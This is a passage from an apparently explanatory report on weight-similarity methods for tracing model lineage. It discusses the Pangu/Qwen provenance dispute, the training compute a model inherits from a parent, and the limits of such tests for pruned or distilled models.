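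GhostSpec provides some further support for HonestAGI's claim. Among the models that Wang and colleagues compared with Pangu, the most similar were Qwen 2.5 14B and a fine-tuned version of it, while Llama 2 13B and another unrelated model showed almost no similarity. A match with the same family is harder to attribute to chance when two different measures show it. However, both measures depend largely on attention weights, so they are not fully independent. Wang and colleagues say that confirmation would need more evidence, and Zhang and Goldstein likewise list Pangu as a model of unclear origin.

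The evidence from the dispute therefore shows that Pangu's code includes some of Qwen's and that the two models' weights have unusual statistical similarities, but not that Huawei started from Qwen's weights. A training transcript leading back to random starting weights could settle the matter in Huawei's favour, but Huawei has not published one.

### From shared weights to training compute

Even a certain match with a parent would not show how much compute the grown model inherited, because the developer may have grown an earlier checkpoint. The parent in the earlier example, with 8 billion parameters, took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. A checkpoint saved after the first trillion tokens would have taken only 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, and a model grown from it could still match the finished parent. The examiner can therefore use the parent's published figures for a plausible estimate,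 but would need the developer's records to confirm it.

Two models can match without sharing any training. Zhang and Goldstein trained small models on two datasets, starting some of them from the same random weights. Models with the same starting weights matched even when trained on different text, while those with different starting weights did not match even when trained on the same data. A shared random start is unlikely to explain a match between large models from different companies. It is more plausible within one company, where several models may use the same software and seed.

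Most of these scores are also symmetric, so they don't show which model came first. A small model that matches a large one could be its parent or a pruned descendant. A layer map can help distinguish the two. If two layers of the large model both match one layer of the small model, as happens with SOLAR, duplication is a much better explanation than pruning. Release dates also help, although a developer can hold a model back for months.

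Distillation transfers no weights, so comparing weights can't link a student model to its teacher. In *Training Leaves Traces*, distilled students scored the same as unrelated models. An examiner therefore can't use weights to check whether a developer counted the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Deliberately altering a model can also weaken some of the tests, so a match is stronger evidence that two models share weights than the lack of a match is that they are independent.
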